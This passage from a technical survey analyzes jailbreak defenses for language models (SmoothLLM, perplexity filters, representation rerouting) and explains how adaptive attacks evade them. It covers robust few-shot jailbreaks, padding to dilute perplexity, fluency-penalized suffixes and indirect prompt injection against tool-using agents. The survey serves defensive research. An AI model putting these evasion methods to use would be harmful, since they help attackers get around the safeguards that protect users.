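Here *G* is the harmful request, *S*′ is an altered suffix of the same length, *d*_H counts the positions where the two suffixes differ, and JB is the judge. In words, the jailbreak fails exactly when *k* or more characters of the suffix have changed. If α is the probability that a single altered copy stops the jailbreak, the probability that the whole defense stops it is

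$$\mathrm{DSP}=\Pr\left[X\ge N/2\right]$$

where *X*, the number of copies that stop the jailbreak, follows a binomial distribution with *N* trials and success probability α. This is the same vote seen from the defender's side. The value of α depends on how many of the changed characters happen to land in the suffix. The average Llama 2 prompt in the experiments had 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. At *q* = 10%, the defense changes 16 characters, of which about nine fall in the suffix.

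A modest increase in the number of changes needed to break the suffix takes the defense from almost always working to almost always failing. If five changes are enough, a copy stops the jailbreak about 99% of the time. If it takes eight, a copy stops it about 80% of the time, and the attacker still loses nearly every vote of ten. If it takes twelve, a copy stops it only about 10% of the time, and the attacker wins nearly every vote.

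In image classification, the comparable guarantee covers every change to a picture up to a given size, including changes no attacker has thought of yet. SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only brittle suffixes and provides no evidence that attackers can't find less brittle ones.

The assumption is also too strict to be literally true of most attacks. If two very different suffixes of the same length both work for a request, neither is *k*-unstable, because one of them is a heavily altered version of the other that still succeeds. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it rarely holds. The ASR declined gradually as they changed more characters and did not drop to zero at any threshold. For patch changes to GCG suffixes on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

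$$\mathrm{ASR}(k)=0.165\,e^{-0.112k}+0.043$$

which gives about 10% after ten changes and levels off at 4.3% however many characters change.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack still works with probability at most ε on a copy with at least *k* changes in the suffix. In their worked example, an operator accepts ε = 5%, finds from test data that this requires *k* = 6, and needs about ten copies to stop GCG-style attacks at least 95% of the time. The weaker assumption is more realistic, but the operator has to estimate ε from existing attacks, and a new attack could have a very different ε. The analysis also assumes the attacker does not adapt to the defense.

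Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, derive a bound for any defense that votes over altered prompts. To keep the failure rate below δ, it is enough that

$$\alpha\ge\frac{1}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

For ten copies and a failure rate of 5%, the bound requires α, the probability that each copy stops the jailbreak, to be at least 89%. The bound is described as tight, but the exact vote formula requires only about 70%. In either case, α must still be measured, and the measurement applies only to the attacks used.

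### Broken suffixes and hidden gradients

SmoothLLM can lower the measured attack success rate (ASR) in two ways. Its random changes break adversarial suffixes that fail when a few characters change, which is a real obstacle to attacks that use them. It also puts random sampling and a yes-or-no vote between the attacker's text and the final answer, so the attacker has no gradient for the system as a whole. This second effect is gradient masking, and it protects the model only until someone finds a way to search without that gradient.

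SmoothLLM's main results against GCG show only that random changes to the prompt break GCG's adversarial suffixes. Robey and colleagues optimized those suffixes on an undefended model and submitted them to the defended one, so the attacks didn't need a gradient through the defense. The low attack success rate was measured under a narrow threat model in which the attacker doesn't know about the defense. Gradient masking matters once the attacker knows about SmoothLLM and tries to optimize against it.

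Robey and colleagues state in a formal proposition that SmoothLLM is not differentiable and "therefore it cannot be adaptively attacked by GCG." The premise is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. A judge's verdict on an undefended model's output isn't differentiable either, and GCG avoids the problem by minimizing a differentiable substitute, the loss on a compliant opening phrase. An attacker can look for a similar substitute to use against SmoothLLM.

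The standard way to attack a randomized defense is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues used against image classifiers. It works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so an attacker can estimate the gradient by averaging over a handful of random changes. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) adapted the method to randomized text defenses, before the current generation of chatbots.

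An attacker targeting SmoothLLM would minimize the average loss over many altered copies of the prompt, which favors suffixes that keep working after random changes. Robey and colleagues considered this attack but dropped it because changing a character can change how many tokens the text splits into. The gradients for different copies then have different dimensions, so GCG can't add them together.

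That obstacle applies only to the gradients. The loss for each altered copy is a single number, however many tokens the copy has, so an attacker can still average the losses and keep the candidate with the lowest average. This search requires no gradient through the defense, but it takes more computation. A standard GCG run tests 256,000 candidates, so testing each on ten altered copies would take 2.56 million runs of the model.

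Robey and colleagues instead built a surrogate that makes several copies of the tokenized suffix, replaces a random share of the tokens in each, and averages the loss. All copies now have the same length, so GCG can use their gradients. Against the real defense with ten copies, suffixes optimized on this surrogate were no more successful than suffixes optimized for an undefended model.

This was a reasonable first test, but it is weak evidence that SmoothLLM withstands adaptive attacks. Replacing a character can split one familiar token into several unusual ones, so it has a different effect from replacing a whole token. The surrogate also leaves the harmful request intact, whereas SmoothLLM alters it along with the suffix. GCG is also an unreliable optimizer, even against undefended models. The attack may have failed because no suffix can survive the random changes, because the surrogate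 was too unlike the defense, or because GCG couldn't find a suffix that works.

### Jailbreaks that survive the changes

Many jailbreaks have no suffix, so an attacker doesn't have to make one that survives random changes. If a jailbreak relies on its meaning, for example through a fictional setting or a false pretext, a model can usually still understand it after a few characters change. Robey and colleagues compared SmoothLLM's effect on GCG and PAIR, using ready-made jailbreaks from a public benchmark and ten copies of each prompt with 5% of the characters changed.

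| Attack and defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, no defense | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG, SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR, no defense | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

SmoothLLM stopped almost all GCG attacks but cut PAIR's success rate by only about half on Vicuna and GPT-4. These figures probably understate the problem, since the PAIR prompts were made in advance and not adapted to the defense. *CCJA* (2025) later reported that SmoothLLM countered GCG effectively but struggled with other jailbreaks written in coherent text.

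*Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that puts invented examples of a model complying with harmful requests before the real request. The attack searches for the set of examples that makes a compliant answer most likely, and a version designed for SmoothLLM searches for examples that still work after random changes. That version has the same aim as expectation over transformation, but it works without a gradient because the search needs only the model's scores for possible next tokens.

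With eight examples, the attack succeeded against SmoothLLM on at least 80% of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, for all three kinds of change and every tested share of changed characters from 5% to 20%. SmoothLLM had some effect, since the success rate fell as the share of changed characters rose, especially with fewer examples. Llama 2 had resisted nearly all of the ready-made GCG and PAIR jailbreaks even without a defense.

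The attack inserts the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, so a service that strips those markers from user input would presumably block this version. Still, the result contradicts any general claim that attackers can't adapt to SmoothLLM. It also indicates that the surrogate test failed more because of the limits of GCG and its suffixes than because of the strength of the defense.

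### Paraphrasing and retokenization

Other defenses change the prompt in ways that preserve more of its meaning. In paraphrasing, a second language model rewrites the prompt before the main model sees it. The rewrite should keep the meaning of an ordinary question but is unlikely to reproduce a meaningless suffix exactly. Retokenization keeps the text the same but splits it into different tokens, for example by dividing a common word into two fragments. The model then receives the suffix as a different token sequence from the one GCG optimized.

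Retokenization and paraphrasing, like SmoothLLM, rely on attacks being brittle. Retokenization breaks attacks that depend on exact tokens, while paraphrasing breaks the larger group that depends on exact wording. But a good paraphrase preserves a persuasive pretext. Lin and colleagues note that paraphrasing maintains helpfulness but often fails to reject harmful prompts, whereas SmoothLLM rejects them more reliably but also refuses some harmless ones. Zheng and colleagues attacked seven defenses on Llama 2, including retokenization, and reported an attack success rate above 95% in most cases.

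Robey later helped to develop a version of SmoothLLM that replaces the character changes with changes that preserve meaning. The resulting paper, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), reports that character changes give only moderate protection against PAIR and can make ordinary questions unintelligible to the model. Lin and colleagues combine the two approaches by damaging each copy at random and then repairing it, for instance by correcting the spelling, summarizing or translating, so that the model receives normal text.

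Rewriting the prompt with a model adds a component that attackers can target. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that an extra model for paraphrasing or judging takes more computation and may itself need a defense. It exempts SmoothLLM from this criticism, but SmoothLLM also needs a judge to classify each response before it takes a vote. Robey and colleagues used a list of refusal phrases as the judge for GCG attacks and a trained classifier for PAIR attacks.

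They also used the same judge to run the vote and to score the final answer, so a harmful answer that the judge missed would count as harmless both times. The phrase list also counted some harmless replies as jailbreaks because they contained no standard refusal. For example, when the changes were heavy, Llama 2 sometimes replied that the question was a jumble of unrelated words.

### When random changes weaken refusals

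Random changes can also turn a refusal into a harmful answer. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) took 450 harmful requests, made 25 randomly altered versions of each, and sent them to 17 models without any optimization. In the main tests, the alterations affected 5% of the prompt's length and raised the success rate by about 11 to 21 percentage points on safety-trained models from the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 families.

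Editing, inserting or deleting scattered characters usually worked much better than adding a random string to the prompt, sometimes by a factor of two or more. Vega and colleagues suspect this is because scattered changes alter the tokens of the request itself, so the request is still understandable but no longer resembles the examples from the model's safety training. They did not test this explanation directly.

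Part of the gain comes from having 25 attempts. In the main experiment, the models always chose the most probable next token, so the unaltered request had only one possible answer while the altered versions had 25. When Vega and colleagues let the models sample different answers to the unaltered request, random changes generally reduced the success rate, but deleting characters still helped on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3. The changes therefore weaken some refusals, but the effect is smaller than in the headline figures.

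Repeated tries don't defeat SmoothLLM, because its vote requires harmful answers from most of the altered copies. If each altered copy of a plain harmful request has a 10% chance of getting a harmful answer, 25 independent tries have about a 93% chance of producing at least one, but a SmoothLLM vote with ten copies has only a 0.015% chance of a harmful majority. A defense that alters the prompt once and returns the model's answer lacks this protection, and it could make the model less safe against people who make harmful requests without using an attack.

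### Cost and what a defender can claim

SmoothLLM runs the model *N* times for every prompt. Robey and colleagues describe this as efficient because the defense takes about four seconds per prompt, while GCG needs 90 minutes or more to produce a suffix. They also say the defense uses five to six orders of magnitude fewer queries than GCG, but their own figures put the difference closer to four. GCG makes 256,000 queries and SmoothLLM makes 10 to 20, a ratio of about 13,000 to 26,000.

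The comparison is also less favorable to the defense than it looks, because an attacker can compute a suffix once and reuse it, while the defender must run extra computation on every message from every user, and nearly all of those messages are harmless. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) describes running the model many times per input as impractical for real services.

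Answer quality falls more than Robey and colleagues' summary suggests. They call the trade-off "modest, yet non-negligible" and say that scores on the OpenBookQA test are particularly close to those of the undefended models. The table shows their results with ten copies of the prompt and 5% of characters changed, next to the score expected from random guessing.

| Test and model | Undefended | SmoothLLM, swap | SmoothLLM, patch | Guessing |
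|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, Llama 2 | 76.7% | 62.1% | 67.0% | 50% |
| PIQA, Vicuna | 77.4% | 66.1% | 68.7% | 50% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama 2 | 33.8% | 23.2% | 26.8% | 25% |
| OpenBookQA, Vicuna | 33.1% | 23.2% | 25.4% | 25% |

On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, swaps erased more than half of Llama 2's advantage over guessing. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, they left both models slightly below chance. Swaps produced some of the least accurate answers, but they also brought GCG's success rate below 1% more consistently than the other changes did.

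As a remedy, Robey and colleagues propose that the defense answer the original prompt unless every altered copy produces a harmful answer. They report that this restores answer quality on an instruction-following test and keeps GCG's ASR at 2% or less. The low ASR is hard to reconcile with the rule as described, because a brittle suffix fails in the altered copies and the rule would then pass it to the model intact. Lin and colleagues use a more coherent rule, in which the system answers the original prompt only if the model answers more than half of the altered copies, and refuses otherwise.

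The evidence for SmoothLLM is strongest against attackers who reuse existing suffixes. GCG suffixes optimized on Llama 2 worked 16.6% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 27.9% on Google's PaLM 2, and SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% with the best settings. A provider can fairly claim that random changes stop most copied GCG suffixes and force an attacker to find a jailbreak that still works after such changes. The evidence doesn't show that these jailbreaks are rare, since PAIR produced them although it wasn't designed to, and Zheng and colleagues found them for most of the requests they tested.

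## Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter tries to detect adversarial suffixes by using a language model to measure how improbable a prompt's wording is, and it blocks prompts that score above a threshold. SmoothLLM, by contrast, alters every prompt because it cannot detect which ones contain a suffix.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, define the perplexity of a text *x* with *t* tokens as

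$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right]$$

Here *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₍<ᵢ₎) is the probability the model assigns to token *i* given the tokens before it. The negative natural logarithm of this probability is the token's surprisal, measured in nats, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. If the model assigned every token a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity would be 20.

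GCG suffixes have high perplexity because GCG chooses tokens only for their effect on the model's answer. The loss in plain GCG has no term for fluency, so the search usually ends with a string of unrelated word fragments and symbols, even though fluent suffixes may also work.

### Scoring the whole prompt

Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts from GCG and about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven datasets. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000, and all scored above 200 except some that still contained the placeholder text from which the search starts. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were mostly single words or short phrases, especially ones with foreign words, mathematics, code or misspellings.

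Because of this overlap, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and prompt length. GCG prompts are fairly long because they contain a full request plus a suffix, while many of the harmless prompts with extreme perplexity are very short. On test data, the classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts, and the reported scores imply about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which have about the same perplexity as normal text.

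Jain and colleagues tested a simpler filter on five small chat models from 2023, with each model scoring its own prompts. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. The filter therefore passes every AdvBench request that has no suffix, leaving the model's safety training as the defense. With GCG suffixes attached, the filter blocked at least 99% of the prompts on every model. It also blocked an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, ranging from 2.7% to 11.1% across models.

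### Dilution and windows

A score for the whole prompt is an average, so an attacker can lower it by adding ordinary text. Suppose that each of the 20 tokens in a suffix has a surprisal of 9 nats (a probability of about 1 in 8,100) and that each ordinary token has a surprisal of 3 nats (1 in 20). With 20 ordinary tokens, the perplexity of the prompt is

$$\exp\left(\frac{20\cdot 9+20\cdot 3}{40}\right)=e^{6}\approx 403$$

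With 180 ordinary tokens, it is

$$\exp\left(\frac{20\cdot 9+180\cdot 3}{200}\right)=e^{3.6}\approx 37$$

Both prompts contain the same suffix. A threshold of 100 would block the short prompt but pass the long one, which scores not far above the 20 that ordinary text gets in this example.

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, showed that dilution works in practice. They trained three small models never to write the word "purple", a stand-in for harmful content that can be detected without a judge, and added a perplexity filter. Together, the filter and the trained model stopped every ordinary GCG suffix. The researchers then put a bland paragraph, repeated five times, in front of each prompt. The defense now stopped only 0%, 6.7% and 24.2% of attacks on the three models. Almost all the padded attacks had lower perplexity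 than any natural prompt, so lowering the threshold could not have helped.

Repetition makes the padding especially effective, because a language model that has seen a passage once can predict the next copy almost perfectly. Repeating the malicious text can also disguise it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) examines documents planted for an AI system to retrieve. Their average perplexity under GPT-2 was 154.1, compared with 46.6 for clean documents, but repeating their content moved them into the range of fluent text.

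Jain and colleagues address dilution with a windowed filter. It splits the prompt into ten-token chunks and blocks the prompt if any chunk's perplexity is over the threshold. In the example above, a suffix of 20 tokens always fills at least one whole chunk, which has a perplexity of *e*⁹, or about 8,100, however much ordinary text surrounds it. In their tests, no GCG prompt passed the windowed filter on any of the models.

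Scoring chunks separately makes the filter more likely to flag harmless prompts, because a short chunk has less text to average out an oddity. A rare name or a typo with a surprisal of 13 nats raises the perplexity of a 200-token prompt only from about 20 to 21, but it raises the perplexity of its own ten-token chunk to 55. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that doubling the last letter of a four-word sentence raised its GPT-2 perplexity from 137 to 1,045. A long prompt also contains more chunks, and any of them can trigger the filter.

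The windowed filter blocked 8.9% of ordinary instructions on average. On Guanaco, the rate rose from 5.7% with the whole-prompt filter to 16.2% with the windowed one, although on two of the five models the windowed filter blocked slightly fewer instructions than the whole-prompt filter. Jain and colleagues call it untenable to lose about one harmless prompt in ten. The problem is worse when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the filter catches every attack, a false-alarm rate of 8.9% means that only about 1% of the blocked prompts are attacks.

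*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* looks for individual adversarial tokens, using their context as well as their probabilities. This could locate a suffix more precisely than scoring fixed chunks, but it still depends on the attack containing improbable tokens.

### Optimizing against the filter

A filter that outputs only "pass" or "block" provides no useful gradient for an attack, because nearly all small changes to the input leave its output unchanged. This form of gradient masking, known as shattered gradients, also occurs with the rounding step in Goodfellow's image example.

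The masking is easy to undo because the score behind the verdict is smooth. Perplexity comes from the probabilities of a language model, so an attacker who has that model can compute how the score would respond to each possible token swap, just as GCG does for its usual loss. The attacker ignores the threshold during the search and adds the score to the objective as a penalty. Jain and colleagues used

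$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

where 𝓛_target is the loss on the compliant opening phrase, 𝓛_ppl is the penalty for high perplexity, and α sets the balance between them. The same penalty can go with other attack objectives, such as matching the model's internal activations to chosen ones. Because GCG runs the model on every candidate anyway, an attacker can also simply discard candidates that score above the threshold, which requires no gradient through the filter at all.

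An attacker who doesn't know which model the filter uses can measure perplexity with a different one, since ordinary English tends to have low perplexity under any competent model. However, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different language models are not comparable, so text that is well below the threshold under one model may be above it under another.

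Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that GCG optimized the combined objective poorly. As they increased α, the attack success rate quickly fell below the rate for harmful requests with no suffix. At α = 0.1, the largest value at which the attack was still useful, the suffixes almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one.

At the same α, shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to ten raised the ASR before filtering from 32% to 52%, and raised the share of suffixes that passed the ten-token windowed filter from 17% to 32%. Five-token suffixes had an ASR of 34% before filtering and passed 27% of the time. If passing the filter and breaking the model were independent, about 17% of the ten-token attacks would do both. The filter therefore made attacks much harder for GCG, but not impossible.

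The attackers had the gradient of the perplexity score, so gradient masking can't explain why these attacks failed. Weak search is a more likely cause. GCG changes one token at a time, and a swap that makes the text more fluent will often undo the attack's effect on the model's answer.

### Fluent attacks

Later attacks avoid the problem by starting from plausible text. *AdvPrompter* (2024) trains a second language model to write suffixes for the target, without needing the target's gradients. A language model normally produces fluent text, so the search does not start from gibberish. Once trained, AdvPrompter writes a suffix in one or two seconds, compared with 20 minutes to several hours for earlier optimizers, and it can adapt the suffix to a new request.

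*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position instead of writing only from left to right. The attacker supplies the harmful answer and has the model fill in a prompt that could have led to it. The resulting prompts have about the same perplexity under the target model as ordinary user prompts.

These attacks are fluent throughout, but an attacker can also make the suspicious part very short. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes suffixes that average 3.16 tokens, against 20 for the methods it compares. In the earlier arithmetic, even three tokens of gibberish would raise the perplexity of a ten-token chunk only to *e*⁴·⁸, about 120, compared with 8,100 for a chunk made entirely of gibberish. The best of these suffixes are also natural phrases, so no window scores high. Under a windowed filter,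 three older attacks had an ASR of 0%, while COLD-Attack, the only one of the four with a fluency term in its objective, still had 26%.

The comparison with COLD-Attack doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, since the four methods differ in other ways. But *LatentBreak* (2025) found a similar divide. Its attack replaces words in the request without changing the meaning or adding a suffix. A filter based on the highest perplexity of any ten-token window reduced the ASR of GCG, GBDA and two other earlier attacks to almost zero, while LatentBreak kept a substantial ASR on all the open models tested.

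The filters can also fail against attacks that take little compute. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) tested reusable suffixes against a whole-prompt filter with a threshold of 1,000, the value that Alon and Kamfonas had found best for a simple cutoff. It concludes that filters tuned to catch GCG are insufficient against suffixes whose perplexity overlaps that of ordinary instructions. It suggests that scoring only the suffix could recover part of the protection, but a defender would first have to know where the suffix begins.

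The most recent evidence concerns jailbreaks that rely on meaning. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of such attacks at five thresholds. It flagged none of them, although 346 of the attacks succeeded. The paper describes this as a failure of deployment, because the detector was designed for a different kind of attack. A low ASR against GCG does not show that a filter can detect these prompts, so an evaluator who tests a filter only with GCG is using too narrow a threat model.

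### Indirect prompt injection

Some defenses against indirect prompt injection also use perplexity filters. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants content that the model was trained to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker targets the user by hiding instructions in an email, review or other outside text that an AI agent reads while working for the user. The attacker wants the agent to take an action the user never requested. The instructions may look harmless, so a model that refuses every harmful question can still follow them.

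*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on 100 cases. In half of the cases, the injected instructions told the agent to do something directly harmful, such as sending money, and in the rest they told it to find private data and send it to the attacker. One agent used Vicuna 7B and the other a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to call tools. An attack counted as successful if the agent issued the commands the attacker wanted, which is easier to verify than whether an answer is harmful.

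The defenses included warnings in the prompt, markers around outside text, paraphrasing, further training on attacks and trained detector models. Some worked well against the original injections. Further training cut the ASR on the Vicuna agent from 56% to 12%, for example. Zhan and colleagues then designed an attack for each defense, assuming full access to the agent and the defense. To get past a detector, they searched for a string that would trigger the unwanted action and also make the detector classify the text as harmless. Every defense failed, with an ASR above 50%. They tested only six of the eight defenses on the Llama 3 agent, because the other two didn't suit its fixed conversation format.

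Zhan and colleagues set the perplexity filter's threshold high enough to pass all the original injections, which were in ordinary English. The filter caught 65% of the injections that contained a string generated by GCG. To evade it, they used a version of AutoDAN, a relative of GCG that builds its string from left to right and favors tokens that read naturally. The filter caught only 1% of the injections with AutoDAN strings.

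| Attack on the perplexity filter | ASR, Vicuna agent | ASR, Llama 3 agent |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, optimized without the filter | 24% | 22% |
| AutoDAN, optimized for fluency | 76% | 61% |

An evaluator who tested only with GCG would have reported an ASR less than half as high as a suitable attack achieves. However, the filter was lenient. It averaged perplexity over the agent's entire tool response, which helps the attacker by diluting the adversarial string, and a windowed filter might have caught more of the GCG strings. Zhan and colleagues also didn't test combinations of defenses or measure false alarms.

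AutoDAN made the Vicuna agent open with the exact target phrase less often than any other attack did, but its attack success rate (ASR) was high because the agent often announced the same action in slightly different words. Counting only exact matches would therefore have made the agent look more resistant to AutoDAN than it was.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same pattern for Google's Gemini 1.5 models. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings and poorly against one that produces readable text.

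### What a filter achieves

A perplexity filter reliably removes long strings of improbable tokens. This is useful because anyone can paste a published GCG suffix into a chat window, and the filter blocks most of those attempts even if the model has no resistance to them. Computing perplexity takes one pass through a language model, which can be as small as GPT-2, whereas SmoothLLM runs the main model about ten times.

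A filter also makes attacks harder by ruling out the simplest form of GCG. That was a serious obstacle in 2023, but it is a smaller one now that attackers can use a trained model to generate fluent suffixes in seconds, although they still have to train the model first. The filter adds almost no difficulty for people who write jailbreaks by hand, because their prompts already have ordinary perplexity.

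Jain and colleagues suggest sending flagged prompts to another defense instead of rejecting them. If that defense were paraphrasing, their windowed filter's average false-alarm rate would mean rewording about one harmless prompt in eleven. False alarms would be less harmful than under outright rejection, but fluent attacks would still pass the filter and reach the model without being paraphrased.

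## Representation rerouting

Perplexity filters and random character changes act on the prompt, so they often miss jailbreaks written in ordinary language. Representation rerouting (RR) changes the model itself. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues train a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it begins to produce harmful content, whatever the prompt. They call this family of methods "circuit breakers". Three of them also co-wrote the paper that introduced GCG.

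They argue that ordinary refusal training teaches a model to begin with a refusal but leaves the harmful answer available to any attacker who gets past the refusal. Defenders can't list every possible jailbreak, but they can collect examples of the answers they want to prevent. RR therefore trains on harmful answers and needs no examples of attacks.

### The training method

For each token in a text, every layer of a language model produces a vector called a representation, or internal state. Representation rerouting (RR) uses two sets of text to compare these vectors between the frozen original model and a copy being trained.

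Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write the harmful requests and answers in the circuit breaker set. They discarded any that closely matched the wording of HarmBench's test requests. When a model already refuses well, a harmful request puts it into a refusing state, so the training never reaches the harmful state. For such models, they removed the requests and kept only the harmful answers.

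The retain set contains text that the model should handle as before. It includes ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous, and for Llama 3 it also includes examples of correct refusals.

Each set has its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\mathrm{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\,\mathrm{rep}_{\text{cb}}(x_s))\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_r=\big\lVert \mathrm{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_r)-\mathrm{rep}_{\text{cb}}(x_r)\big\rVert_2$$

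Here *x*ₛ is a harmful text, *x*ᵣ is a text from the retain set, and rep is the internal state of either the original model or the copy with circuit breakers. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The rerouting loss 𝓛ₛ therefore falls as the copy's state turns away from the original's and stops falling once the two are perpendicular. The retain loss 𝓛ᵣ is the distance between the two models' states, so it penalizes any change on harmless text.

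At step *t* of *T*, the training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

For Llama 3, α is 10 and *T* is 150. During training, the weight on rerouting falls from 10 to 5 and the weight on retaining rises from 0 to 5, so the training disrupts the harmful states first and then repairs the side effects. It applies the losses at layers 10 and 20, adjusts only small add-on matrices, and takes about 20 minutes on one data-center processor.

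The rerouting loss rewards the model for leaving the original direction but doesn't specify a new one. It doesn't train the model to write a refusal, and the later layers receive vectors unlike those they normally process. Zou and colleagues report that, under attack, the model often starts a harmful answer and then switches to meaningless text before it reveals anything useful.

They also looked at when the change happens. When they gave Llama 3 the first words of a harmful answer, its internal states from layer 10 onward had already diverged from the original model's before it generated a token. When they disguised the key word in a similar test on Mistral 7B, the states diverged only after the model began generating text.

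The training data affects how well RR works. Leaving refusals out of Llama 3's retain set lowered the average ASR across six attacks from 2.5% to 0.6%, but made the model less capable. Training on only one category of harm protected best against requests in that category and similar ones. RR needs examples of the harms the defender wants to prevent, though it may not need examples of attacks.

### The original results

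In 2024, Zou and colleagues tested RR on HarmBench requests, using HarmBench's classifier to judge the responses and checking its results manually. Some of their attacks require access that an ordinary user lacks. In prefilling, the attacker writes the compliant opening of the answer and the model continues from there. In the embedding attack, the attacker optimizes input vectors directly, without matching them to tokens. In the RepE attack, the attacker alters the model's internal states during the answer to make refusal less likely.

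TAP-T reuses jailbreaks that a language model wrote against a different target. AutoDAN here is a genetic search over prompts, unrelated to the left-to-right method of the same name that Zhan and colleagues used against a perplexity filter. The adversarially trained Mistral is the one Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG.

| Attack | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, adversarial training | Mistral 7B, RR | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3 8B, RR |
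|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| TAP-T | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Translation | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
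| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| RepE attack | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Adversarial training did slightly better than RR against GCG, the attack used in that training, and against translated requests. RR did better against everything else, often by a wide margin.

RR also seemed to do little harm to the models' general abilities. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation and instruction-following out of 10, Llama 3 went from 8.05 to 8.00 and Mistral from 7.60 to 7.53, whereas adversarial training lowered Mistral's score to 6.00. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by half a point for Llama 3 and did not change for Mistral, although both models dropped about two points on one of the six, HellaSwag, which tests commonsense reasoning.

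Zou and colleagues also applied RR to a model that accepts images. An attack that optimized the pixels succeeded on 91.0% of 133 harmful requests to the original model and 14.3% with RR. An AI agent forced to begin its answer with a function call complied with 82% of harmful requests without RR and 14% with it. Another model, Cygnet, combined RR with other methods. Its ASR was zero for every attack in the table except the embedding attack, which reached 7.9%, but a jailbreaker reportedly broke it within three hours.

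### Why target-string attacks fail

GCG tries to make the model begin its answer with a compliant phrase. If *o* is that opening, the probability of a harmful answer to a prompt *x* is

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x)=P(o\mid x)\,P(\text{harm}\mid o,x)+P(\text{not } o\mid x)\,P(\text{harm}\mid \text{not } o,x)$$

GCG's loss falls as *P*(*o* | *x*) rises and does not include the other terms. This works on most safety-trained models because they usually continue as they began. The prefilling attack gives a rough estimate of how often they do, since it supplies the opening and the model writes the rest. The original Llama 3 continued with a harmful answer 84.9% of the time, compared with 3.3% with RR.

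A GCG search could therefore fully minimize its loss and still fail to jailbreak the model. A suffix that makes the opening certain has zero loss, but if the model then continues as it did after prefilling, the ASR is about 3%. The suffix might also change what follows the opening, but the loss does not favor suffixes that do.

Adversarial training made the compliant opening rare in Mistral's responses, so GCG did badly, but the model still gave a harmful answer 46.9% of the time when the attacker supplied the opening. GCG also had a low ASR against representation rerouting, but there the reason was that the opening rarely led to a harmful answer.

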